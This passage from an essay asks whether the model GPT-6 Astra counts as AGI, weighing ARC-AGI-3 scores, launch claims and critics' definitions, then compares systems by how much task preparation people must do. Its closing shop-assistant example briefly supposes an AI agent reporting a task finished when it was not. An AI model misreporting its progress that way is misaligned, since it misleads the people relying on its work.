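Chollet's own games show how difficult this is. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that any rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* described a study of 458 people and said: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra then nearly completed the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as writing "we are not claiming that it is AGI". He pointed out that ARC Prize had said at the launch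 that a perfect score wouldn't be proof.

The foundation's position is consistent, because passing the games might be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient, just as a child must recognise letters to read but needs other skills too. In that case, though, no score on the games could ever show that AGI had arrived. The foundation offers another standard, that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", but that phrase doesn't specify how closely the system's learning must resemble a human's, or on which tasks.

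### Is Astra AGI?

The dispute over Astra began at its launch on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

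On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". He had already told a podcaster in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026). Huang clearly does, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem, because his claim can't be checked without one.

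Brockman's claim is vague in a different way. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the AGI era is beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". This fits the idea that there is no sharp line, but it also makes the claim hard to refute, since if Astra fails, someone can always say that the next model will be the one.

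OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step office work. According to Live Science, it also ranked lower than its predecessor had on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. These scores don't compare Astra directly with human workers, but they are not what one would expect from a system that outperforms people at most paid work.

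Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, drew up for a bet in late 2024. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that they would treat success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of his criteria.

The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that he also helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop a definition of AGI, and argues that several of his ten tasks require something closer to superintelligence. Forrester has a point, because the tasks include writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which very few people could do. But Marcus didn't invent the list in response to Astra. Astra might not meet the Hendrycks definition either,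 since it requires full marks for long-term memory, and Forrester says that what Astra learns "dies with the run".

Forrester classifies Astra as AGI, though only "barely competent", using criteria it published in August 2025. Setting the criteria in advance was fair, but they are easy to meet. A system reaches the first of Forrester's four stages if it acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", and many people would call such a system narrow. Forrester also sells advice to companies on preparing for AGI.

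In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and is pleased that it builds symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he has long recommended. His more interesting objection concerns how robust this ability is, which he considers the key question. He expects Astra to do best where its answers are easy to verify and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Researchers can test this prediction without agreeing on what AGI is.

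Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an essay in *Nature*, that claims of this kind weaken AGI's original meaning of flexible competence across many environments. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition also required a system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and to be usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. Semafor reports that the physicist who invented the term recently said that AGI was already here.

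Astra meets some of the weaker definitions of general intelligence but not the more demanding ones. Even the weakest claim that it is generally intelligent rests on more than ranking stored pages.

### Who prepares the task?

A search engine is clearly not AGI, even if people dispute whether Astra is. It is more useful to compare systems by how much people have to do before each one can start on a task, and by what they have to do when they want something its makers didn't plan for.

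| System | Who defines the task? | What happens with a new kind of task? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Its makers choose the operations, and the user turns a problem into a sum | It can't begin until someone works out the steps or adds a function |
| Classic search engine | Its makers define the task as ranking pages, and the user types a query | It returns pages about the task, and the user does the work |
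| Recommender | Its makers choose what to predict and which behaviour to learn from | It keeps making the old prediction until engineers give it new inputs, outputs and goals |
| Watson | IBM's team defines the type of question and arranges the modules | Engineers add modules and examples, then retrain it |
| AI agent of 2026 | The user states a goal, though in some games the agent has to work it out | It can make a plan and write its own tools, but it may fail or misjudge the result |

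The rows don't form a perfect scale. A recommender learns from its customers' behaviour, which Watson never did, but Watson could answer a much wider range of questions. Some systems also fall between rows. A programmable calculator can work out mortgage payments once its owner has written the steps, and Watson could answer many TREC questions even before IBM's engineers adapted it to them.

There is also no precise point at which people stop doing the preparation. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all its own engineering but was bad at judging the results. Someone who wants reliable work from such an agent may still have to break up the task and check each part.

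A system can take instructions from people and still be general. A new shop assistant gets most of her tasks from her manager. If he tells her to sort out the returns, he can expect her to find the receipts, ask about the refund policy and notice that one parcel belongs to another shop. An AI agent with access to the shop's records might manage much of this, but it might also report that it had finished when it hadn't. If the manager types the same instruction into a search engine, he gets a list of pages about handling returns.
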